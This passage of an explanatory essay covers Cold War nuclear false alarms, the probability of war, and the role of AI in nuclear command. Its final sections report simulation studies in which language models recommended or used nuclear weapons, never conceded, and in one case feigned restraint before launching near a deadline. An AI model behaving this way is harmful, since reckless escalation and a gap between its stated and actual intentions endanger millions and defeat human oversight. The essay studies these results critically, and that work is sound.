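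In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine display conferences and another 78 about signals that might have indicated a threat to North America. Only four signals between January 1979 and June 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. One of them came on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook part of an old rocket falling out of orbit for a missile from a submarine. William Odom, the military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, got a call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

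On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. NORAD had been testing new software by simulating a world war on what the U.S. Space Force describes as an off-line backup system, and the test data had somehow reached the live displays. The false data ran for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers cancelled the alert because the satellites and radars showed no missiles.

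Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, and many accounts still repeat this, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly what had gone wrong. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the United States replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

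The alarm of 3 June 1980 came from a feature meant to make the system more reliable. NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts so they could check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip costing less than 50 cents began to replace some of the zeros with 2s. The Strategic Air Command's display showed 2 missiles, then 200, and a few minutes later 2,020.

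Within about two minutes, bomber crews had orders to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD could find no attack, but it couldn't see the false numbers because it had no display of what it was sending. Officers at the command posts soon noticed that the sensors showed nothing and that the numbers followed no sensible pattern and differed from post to post. The alert still lasted 33 minutes, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. Three days later, NORAD restored the same computer configuration to look for the fault, the 2s came back, and the bomber crews ran to their aircraft again.

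In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that the computer problem was "very serious" but that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action. He did not have a full explanation for the fault. NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests. Podvig adds in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) that random 2s from the chip cannot account for displays of 6 and 9,000 missiles on other days.

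Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. Five years later, an official from GAO, Congress's auditing agency, testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because starting a bomber's engines when there is no attack is premature but still many steps from dropping a bomb.

Podvig was more troubled by the officers' behavior. They could see data from the satellites and radars, yet gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers. He found no good reason for the threat assessment conference on 3 June, which began after everyone had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater described the conference as a way to end the incident and inform all parties. In Podvig's view, the officers' checklists were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any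 minute, and that assumption shaped the officers' judgment too. He therefore doubts that having a human in the loop guarantees much, whether the display comes from an old computer or an AI system.

The best-known story from these alarms is also the hardest to date. Robert Gates, who had served on the National Security Council staff, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. By Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when a third call ended the alarm. The National Security Archive's history of November 1979 includes this account, but Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The 2,200 figure fits June better, because the fault then was producing 2s and zeros, but 250 fits neither date. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the one-minute figure does not measure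 how close the president came to a decision.

### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated the launch of an American missile, then of four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite command center south of Moscow, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. The more reliable ground radar picked up nothing in the following minutes. The computer had misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds, at a rare angle to the satellites, as the flames of rocket engines.

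The alarm came less than a month after the Soviet air force shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) also describes high tension over the American missiles about to arrive in Europe. Blair thought the alarm was the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war.

The computer automatically passed such alarms up the chain of command, although popular accounts, such as The Conversation's, say Petrov averted a panicked retaliation by keeping the warning from his superiors. At least three more levels of command would have assessed this warning, and only the top leaders could have ordered a launch. If Podvig is right that Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, the worst likely outcome was a preliminary command to the missile forces. Oleg Kalugin, a former head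 of KGB counterintelligence, thought, however, that a confirmed warning might have led the leadership to consider striking first. Petrov gave his superiors an accurate report when a wrong one might have been dangerous, but he probably didn't save the world single-handedly.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar operators like a Trident missile launched from a submarine. A single missile might have been the start of a larger attack, because a nuclear explosion high above Russia could have blinded its radars. Norway had notified Moscow weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

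The alert activated the briefcase through which the Russian president could authorize a nuclear launch, and Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used it for the first time. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea near Spitsbergen. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, considered the incident one of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms-control negotiator, thought that the warning system had worked as intended and that the danger was exaggerated. Relations with the United States were good in 1995, so Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack. He had a political motive to publicize his use of the briefcase, because he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya.

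### Explosions and launches without an order

A weapon can go off by accident even if no sensor fails. In January 1961, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. One went through most of its arming steps. Parker Jones, a weapons-safety engineer, later wrote that a single low-voltage switch had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. An explosion might also have been mistaken for the start of a Soviet attack.

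A crew could also fire without permission. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the exhausted captain believed a war might have started and ordered his men to prepare the torpedo. In his account, the captain calmed down after talking with Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer traveling on the submarine. Other veterans of the mission have questioned Orlov's account, and nobody recorded the conversation.

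In the 1960s the United States began fitting many of its nuclear weapons with electronic locks, so that crews needed a code to arm them. Locks reduce the risk of unauthorized use but can't prevent every lapse. In 2007, for example, the Air Force mistakenly flew nuclear-armed cruise missiles from a base in North Dakota to one in Louisiana. Delegating launch authority so that a country can retaliate even if its leaders are killed also gives more people the opportunity to start a war.

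### RYaN and Able Archer

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting intelligence operation was called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In a February 1983 directive, which the National Security Archive (2018) has published along with Andropov's speeches, Moscow told agents at KGB stations to monitor things such as evacuation plans for government leaders, the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. Moscow also warned them that an attack would probably come under cover of an exercise.

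Many of these signs would have been poor evidence of an attack. Agents ordered to look for them were likely to find some, since hospitals run blood drives in peacetime and armies hold exercises every year. In 1984 Markus Wolf, the head of East German foreign intelligence, wrote of the need to avoid being deceived and to keep checking whether events amounted to a crisis.

The KGB also used a computer model that expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the episode in 1990, reported that the model combined some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. Soviet experts considered the country safe at 60 percent or more, and by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. The score contained no direct evidence of American intentions. But leaders who believed that the United States would attack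 once it was strong enough could read a falling score as a warning of war, and every American weapon added to the data would seem to confirm their fear.

The United States meanwhile gave the Soviets more to worry about. American warships and aircraft approached Soviet borders in operations that a National Security Agency history described as "calculated to induce paranoia". In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the move from conventional to nuclear war. It followed larger maneuvers that involved 300,000 troops by Soviet estimates. Some Soviet nuclear forces went on combat alert. Eight days after the exercise ended, Dmitri Ustinov, the defense minister, wrote in *Pravda* that NATO's exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for aggression.

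Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force intelligence chief in Europe, learned of unusual Soviet activity and chose not to respond with an alert. If he had, the Soviets would have seen real American preparations on top of the simulated ones. In 1990 the advisory board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

Historians disagree about how serious the scare was. Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, argues that RYaN was nowhere near operational and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. General Viktor Yesin of the Soviet missile forces confirmed the alert but said his colleagues knew NATO was holding an exercise, though they couldn't completely rule out an attack. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev did not remember Able Archer by name. Danilevich recalled frightening moments in 1983 but no sense on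 the General Staff of an immediate threat. The National Security Archive, which takes the scare seriously, also found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. On the available evidence, the exercise did not bring the Soviet Union close to firing, but it did lead nuclear forces to raise their readiness in response to a simulated war.

A false alarm might start the same kind of exchange. In 1980 reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers who saw American bombers preparing for takeoff might raise their own alert and cause a chain reaction. One official could say only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones.

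### How much an alarm proves

Officers who receive an alarm need to know how likely it is to be real, which depends on how rare attacks are as well as how accurate the sensor is. In a hypothetical case, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. Over a million days, there would be about 10 attacks, nearly all of them detected, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real only about 1 percent of the time.

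If a second sensor is just as good and fails independently, both will detect about 9.8 of the 10 attacks. Both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in the million days. When both report an attack, it is real about 91 percent of the time.

A crisis can have the same effect with only one sensor. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100, an alarm is again about 91 percent likely to be real, even though the equipment has not improved. The leader without Perimeter in the earlier example, who would fire once he was 56 percent sure, would therefore ignore the alarm on an ordinary day and fire in a crisis. If the crisis also made false alarms ten times more common, perhaps because both sides were moving forces and changing procedures, the chance that the alarm was real would drop to 50 percent, but he might not know that it had fallen below his threshold.

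A leader could also misjudge the danger of an attack. The Soviet intelligence program RYaN could have contributed to this mistake by persuading leaders that an attack was likely before any sensor had reported one. By contrast, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes some of the skepticism about the November 1979 false alarm to low tension at the time.

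The details of an alarm can matter as much as the alarm itself. Suppose a false alarm is a hundred times more likely than a real attack to show just five missiles. In the crisis example, an officer who sees five should then lower his estimate of the chance that the attack is real from 91 to about 9 percent. Petrov reasoned this way, but a rival that knew officers did so might try to exploit it by starting with a small attack.

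The benefit of a second sensor depends almost entirely on whether its false alarms are independent of the first's. If 1 percent of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, both will give false alarms together about 11 times in a million days instead of once. When both signal an attack, the chance that it is real is then only 47 percent. If they share 10 percent of their false alarms, that chance drops to about 9 percent, and most of the second sensor's benefit is lost.

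American designers tried to avoid this by using both satellites and radars, since sunlight can cause a false reading on an infrared sensor but not on a radar. But both kinds of data passed through NORAD's computers, and a fault there could make it look as though several sensors had detected the same missiles. The Strategic Air Command received data directly from the satellites and from the radars watching for submarine-launched missiles, but it depended on NORAD for data from the radars that tracked missiles from Soviet territory. In June 1980 the direct feeds helped officers recognize the error. The test data of November 1979 simulated a whole attack, so officers could not identify the error from the displays alone and had to check the sensors.

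The example's false-alarm rate is also optimistic if it refers to alarms that reach senior officials. The four threat assessment conferences took place over 18 months, or about one every 137 days, and none involved a real attack.

### Whether complex systems have to fail

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning failures in different parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next and operators have little time to intervene. Nuclear warning systems fit this description fairly well, since thousands of parts around the world supply information for a decision that leaders may have to make within minutes.

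The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He tested it against other scholars' optimistic view that organizations can run dangerous technologies very reliably if they put safety first, build in backups, train their people well and learn from mistakes. He found many more dangerous incidents than he thought that view could explain.

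He was especially skeptical of backups. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to report whether the base still existed if communications failed. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed about seven miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, or if a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, headquarters might have lost contact with the base and the bomber at once, as it would have in an attack. NORAD's line-check messages, which caused the alarm of June 1980, were a smaller example of a safeguard that created a new way to fail.

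The optimists can point out that the backups worked in every alarm described here. Officers checked one source against another, and nobody took an irreversible step. The organizations also learned from the failures. After June 1980, NORAD changed the format of its line checks and installed a display of its outgoing messages. The Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now told him to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds under most conditions. The repairs cost more than $16 million. False reports had not stopped by 1985, but Blair wrote that the warning failures after 1980 did not lead to alerts.

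Sagan replied that good outcomes depended partly on luck. The November 1979 alarm might have been more dangerous if it had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Such a coincidence was plausible, since in March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one missile's track looked threatening enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. Sagan also thought that officials who blamed a cheap chip or a careless technician avoided asking whether the system itself was badly designed.

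Perrow's theory gives good reason to expect more failures, but it doesn't give the chance that one will lead to war. The repairs and cross-checks could keep that chance very low without reducing it to zero.

### What 80 years without nuclear war can prove

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is r and stays the same, the chance of at least one war in 80 years is

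1 − (1 − r)^80.

| Yearly risk | Chance of at least one war in 80 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 33% |
| 1% | 55% |
| 2% | 80% |
| 3.7% | 95% |

At a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the world would have had a two-in-three chance of getting through 80 years without a war, and at 3.7 percent, only a 5 percent chance. At 95 percent confidence, the record therefore rules out only yearly risks above about 3.7 percent, or one war every 27 years on average. It is stronger evidence against very high risks than for very low ones. Eighty years without a war is only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, so the record should not change the mind of someone who had strong reasons to believe the higher figure.

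The calculation also assumes that the risk was constant. It was probably much higher in October 1962 than in 1995, and only one country had the bomb until 1949. The result is best understood as a limit on the average past risk, which may be a poor guide to a future with different weapons and rivals.

Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further. If any nuclear war would have killed everyone, people looking back would always see a peaceful record, however dangerous the period had been. The bias would be smaller for a less deadly war. Suppose the yearly risk was 1 percent and a war would have left half as many people alive today. About 45 percent of possible histories would be peaceful, but about 62 percent of the people alive today across all those histories would live in a peaceful one.

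Some philosophers think this calls for a correction to the estimate. Others reply that survival is still evidence of safety, even for people who could not have observed anything else. John Leslie gave the example of a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Even a very large nuclear war would probably leave many survivors, so the bias should be modest for wars in general and matter mainly for the risk of extinction.

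The list of known close calls, like the absence of war, is a biased sample. NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own equipment before June 1980, though its officials guessed there were two or three a year. The Soviet record is much thinner. Some incidents have probably stayed secret, while others have become more dramatic in the retelling. Even if the list were complete and accurate, ten serious alarms without a war would show only, at 95 percent confidence, that the chance of the next one leading to war is no more than 26 percent.

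## AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

During Cold War false alarms, officers had to work out what their screens meant and decide whom to wake. AI could take over some of that work, along with other tasks between the first sign of an attack and a missile launch. Public debate has focused on the launch decision, which most nuclear states have promised to leave to people. But AI is entering nuclear command at earlier stages, where the promises are vaguer.

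### Where AI could enter nuclear command

| Role | What AI could do | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Judge whether sensor data show missiles | Report an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one |
| Intelligence | Look for signs that a rival is preparing to attack | Mistake an exercise for preparations |
| Planning | Match weapons to targets and prepare options | Leave out a limited option, or underestimate the deaths |
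| Advice to leaders | Compare options and predict the rival's response | Recommend escalation on poor grounds |
| Communications | Route messages and detect intruders | Block a genuine order or pass on a false one |
| Launch decision | Order the attack | Start a war before anyone can intervene |

Missile warning was partly automatic long before modern AI. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and that AI could improve how they process, check and present the data. The United States is modernizing its nuclear command equipment, so officials have to decide how much AI to include.

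At the Pentagon, AI in nuclear operations is for now a lower priority than uses such as planning, intelligence analysis and office work, according to the defense analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). As an example of progress in nuclear operations, they cited AI that helps protect command networks from cyberattack.

The Pentagon has used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that government documents and contracting records suggest similar tools are coming to the nuclear forces. They would support "left of launch" operations, which aim to predict a missile launch and prevent it. An analyst can't check such a prediction against radar, because no missile has taken off. The Soviet intelligence program RYaN had the same weakness when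 KGB officers tracked blood donations as a possible sign of an attack. AI could find such apparent signs much faster than they did.

AI could also influence a launch decision through the briefings that leaders receive. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American plan to connect nuclear command to Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a project for sharing data across the armed services. AI would sort the incoming information so that commanders could decide faster. A president's advisers could come to depend on AI's summaries, even though the plan does not let AI choose nuclear targets.

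Other countries publish less. Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that both the United States and China showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. No government has said that it lets AI decide on a launch. The closest claim is General Khalin's statement that the Russian command post at Object 1335 has an automatic mode, but such a mode need not involve AI.

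### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In 2019 two American specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need an AI system for automated retaliation. The system would detect an attack, select a response that leaders had approved in advance, and direct the nuclear forces to carry it out. It would automate more than Perimeter, which by most accounts left the last decision to officers in a bunker.

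*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) summarizes the reasoning for automatic nuclear retaliation. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. If retaliation were automatic, an enemy could not hope to escape it by destroying the American command system before the president could give an order.

The political scientist Nathan Orlando describes the appeal in similar terms, though his article in the journal *Survival* opposes giving AI this role. According to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, he writes that new delivery systems could leave three minutes for a decision, and that the main advantage of a Dead Hand is that retaliation would be certain even if part of the command system had stopped working.

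The proposal also differs from Perimeter because Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions, so a false warning of incoming missiles can't trigger it. A system designed to beat a three-minute deadline would probably have to act before anything had exploded, which would expose it to every kind of false alarm that satellites and radars can produce. It would also lack the delay that made Perimeter somewhat safer.

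Critics have pointed out that engineers would have very little relevant data for training an AI system to help decide on a nuclear launch. No country has fought a nuclear war against another nuclear state, so the system would have to learn what one looks like from simulations, which may leave out things that happen in reality. Orlando recalls that in October 1960 a new American radar in Greenland indicated a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty because its signals had bounced off the rising moon. The data may also reflect what the people collecting it already believe, a problem Schwartz and Horowitz note in the Soviet computer model used in RYaN.

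Keeping a person in the system would not fully solve this problem, because people often trust computers too much, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It could lead an officer to accept a false warning instead of questioning it, as Petrov did. Speed makes such errors harder to correct. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes. Prices soon recovered, but a nuclear launch would leave no comparable chance to undo the mistake.

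An enemy or a third party might also hack the system, either to start a war or to prevent retaliation. Disconnecting it from the internet would help, but the United States and Israel sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges with the Stuxnet virus even though the plant was offline. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, who gave some groups of players a way to hack the other side's nuclear command. Many used it, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 percent of the groups that had it launched a nuclear attack. A vulnerable automatic deterrent might therefore tempt an enemy to strike.

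Submarines are another way to deal with the lack of time, because a submarine at sea doesn't have to fire before an attack lands. The United States already keeps roughly half of its deployed strategic warheads on submarines. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that submarines need orders, and that a decapitating attack might leave nobody to give them. But a government can prepare for that by protecting its communications, dispersing the president's possible successors, or delegating authority, as Britain does with its letters to submarine commanders. Delegation has dangers, but it leaves the final judgment to someone who can learn more about what has happened.

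How much a country gains from automation therefore depends on its forces and geography. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials who worked on nuclear arms control, introduces the subject with the view that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States doesn't. Russia has historically relied more than the United States on land-based missiles, which would at least explain a greater interest in quick retaliation. AI that could find submarines would weaken the advantage the United States gets from its submarines.

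### Whether AI could prevent false alarms

AI might make nuclear war less likely if it helped officers recognize false alarms. It can examine far more data in a few minutes than a person can, and it doesn't get tired. Schwartz and Horowitz report that Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued for such uses in 2021, while insisting that people should always make the decisions about targeting and using nuclear weapons. Better warning would also reduce the chance of missing a real attack, so a rival would be less likely to expect a surprise attack to succeed.

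The improvement could be large. In the earlier example, a sensor gave a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000, and only about 1 percent of its alarms were real. If AI cut false alarms to 1 day in 100,000, making them as rare as attacks, and the sensor still detected 99 percent of attacks, about 50 percent of alarms would be real. In a crisis, when the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 100, the same change would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 91 to 99.9 percent.

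The new sensor greatly reduces the risk of a mistaken launch by an impatient leader but slightly raises it for a cautious one. A leader who fires once he is 56 percent sure of an attack would have acted on any alarm from the old sensor during a crisis. With the new sensor, his chance of firing by mistake on a given day of the crisis falls from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. A leader who requires 95 percent certainty would have waited for more evidence after an alarm from the old sensor. He would now act on a single alarm, so his chance of firing by mistake rises from zero to 1 in 100,000.

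Both leaders also have to know how accurate the new system is. Engineers could run it on old sensor data, but even 60 years of records without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate was below about one in 7,300 days, at 95 percent confidence, which is much weaker than the claim of one in 100,000. They could use the many missile tests and space launches that satellites have observed to test whether the system recognizes a rocket, but they would have only simulations to test whether it recognizes a massed nuclear attack.

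Feeding every sensor into one model is also dangerous. If the same AI interprets both satellite and radar data, a flaw in it could make them seem to agree, as a fault in NORAD's computers could in 1980. Designers could reduce this risk by keeping a separate display of the unprocessed radar data and training officers to read it, but officers used to an excellent AI might stop looking at it.

Despite these difficulties, AI could still help. It could have shortened several Cold War alarms by alerting officers to a computer fault or to sunlight on high clouds. The safest version would help people reject a warning without reducing the time they spend on one that seems genuine.

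### Whether automation makes a threat more believable

Schelling's idea of commitment suggests that a government might want to automate its nuclear threats even if it has enough warning time, because a computer would carry them out without hesitation unless it was programmed to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain.

In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 while Vladimir Putin is still in power. Britain has promised to defend Estonia as a fellow NATO member. Every participant first read an ambiguous threat. Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia and said Russia could detect any such attack, but he did not mention nuclear weapons.

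Participants then read a more explicit scenario, in one of two versions. In the first, Putin said Russia would immediately fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO crossed his line, and he kept the decision to launch for himself. In the second, he made the same threat but said an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order, and in the second they also confirmed that the system was on.

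Schwartz and Horowitz ran the first study with 800 members of the British public in September 2023. About half read each of the two explicit threats. After the ambiguous threat, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and aircraft to defend Estonia fell from 54 to 45 percent.

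People who read the automated threat put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than people who read the human-controlled one. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing Putin's line (20 percent did, compared with 10.9 percent). But they also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by over 13 points. Both kinds of explicit threat made people see Russia as more dangerous, want more defense spending, and support nuclear disarmament less. Automation did not significantly add to these reactions.

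The automated version in that study included a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision instead of Putin. This may have drawn participants' attention to the difference the researchers wanted to measure. In February 2024 they repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people, without that sentence or its counterpart in the human-controlled version. Automation still made nuclear use seem more likely, but its effect on people's willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

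The third study surveyed 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024. Because the group was small, each MP read both explicit threats, in random order.

| Automated threat compared with the human-controlled one | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
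| Willingness to cross Putin's line | Lower | No significant difference | Lower, by about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent after the ambiguous threat, 38.5 percent after the human-controlled one and 39.1 percent after the automated one. Automation hardly changed their estimate, yet it made them less willing to cross Putin's line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when facing a machine that nobody could bargain with, or may have thought that backing down from an automated threat would be easier to explain to voters.

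Either explanation is possible, but the pattern could also be partly chance. Automation changed the perceived risk but not people's willingness to act in the second study, while among MPs it changed willingness to act but not perceived risk. The difference among MPs was small, at 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, and barely statistically significant. The evidence that explicit threats have more effect than ambiguous ones is much stronger than the evidence that automated threats have more effect than human-controlled ones.

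Because the public studies assigned participants at random, they are good evidence that the wording caused the differences between groups. They can't show what a prime minister would do after a real threat, with secret intelligence, calls from allied governments and much more at stake. The experiments also told participants that the automated system existed and was switched on. A real government would have to convince a skeptical enemy of this, and might not want to expose the system to inspection or attack.

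The scenario tests a threat made to protect an invasion, which is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The results are therefore little help in judging whether Lowther and McGiffin's system would better deter a first strike, where the threat to retaliate may already be credible enough. They do suggest that an aggressive government could see some bargaining advantage in automation. That advantage looks smaller in the MPs' answers than in the public's, and MPs are closer to the people such a government would need to frighten.

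### Language models in simulated crises

Governments are more likely to ask language models for advice than to let them launch missiles. Two studies published in 2026 examined how these models behave when given nuclear decisions. Earlier experiments, including one by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, found that older models tended to escalate in simplified war games.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The scenarios included a dispute over resources, a test of an alliance, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

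On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers. Both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was unintended.

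| Share of games in which the model took this step | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Threat of a strategic strike or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column calls for caution because it represents only three events. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a less extreme choice, though those choices were already a final nuclear warning and an expanded nuclear campaign.

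Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of 268 nuclear actions, which included threats and alerts as well as attacks. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a nuclear campaign just before the deadline, while Gemini was predicting a conventional mobilization. A developer who had tested the model only in open-ended crises could have concluded that it was cautious.

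Payne also argues that credible threats can speed up a conflict, but the three games in which a model played itself are thin evidence for this because their results conflict. The two copies of Claude found each other highly credible and reached the nuclear level on turn 4. The two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other just as credible and played for 40 turns. The two copies of Gemini found each other least credible but reached the nuclear level soonest, on turn 1.

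The design probably encouraged aggression in other ways. Every game had a winner, so a model that made peace on poor terms would lose. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, which may partly explain why Gemini tried to appear to be a madman. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

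Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios for *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that had to decide and adding sentences about the danger. Each of eight models answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.

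In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. ERNIE chose a nuclear option least often, in 8 percent of its answers, and GLM most often, in 23 percent. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

The same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, although the only planned difference between runs was the order of the options. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent. An official who asked such a model once would see a recommendation and a reason for it, but no sign that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

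The nuclear share also varied by country, averaging 31 percent across models when North Korea had to decide and 10 percent when the United States did. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this difference bias, since some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. Adding sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the nuclear share for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM.

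Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in 64 percent of Payne's games but chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions. Part of the difference arises because each game offers many opportunities to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged roughly 16 turns, and a model with an independent 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 28 percent of games of that length. The rest of the difference presumably comes from features of the games, such as the growing losses, the rival's escalation and the need to win.

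The benchmark's questions are multiple choice and in English, and they don't allow for bargaining over time. It also has no human answers, so it can't show whether the models are more warlike than presidents or generals. Both studies tested particular versions of general-purpose models, while a military system would have its own instructions, data and tools. The results are good reason to test any such system repeatedly and under time pressure before asking for its advice, but they don't show how often that advice would lead to war.

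### What states have promised

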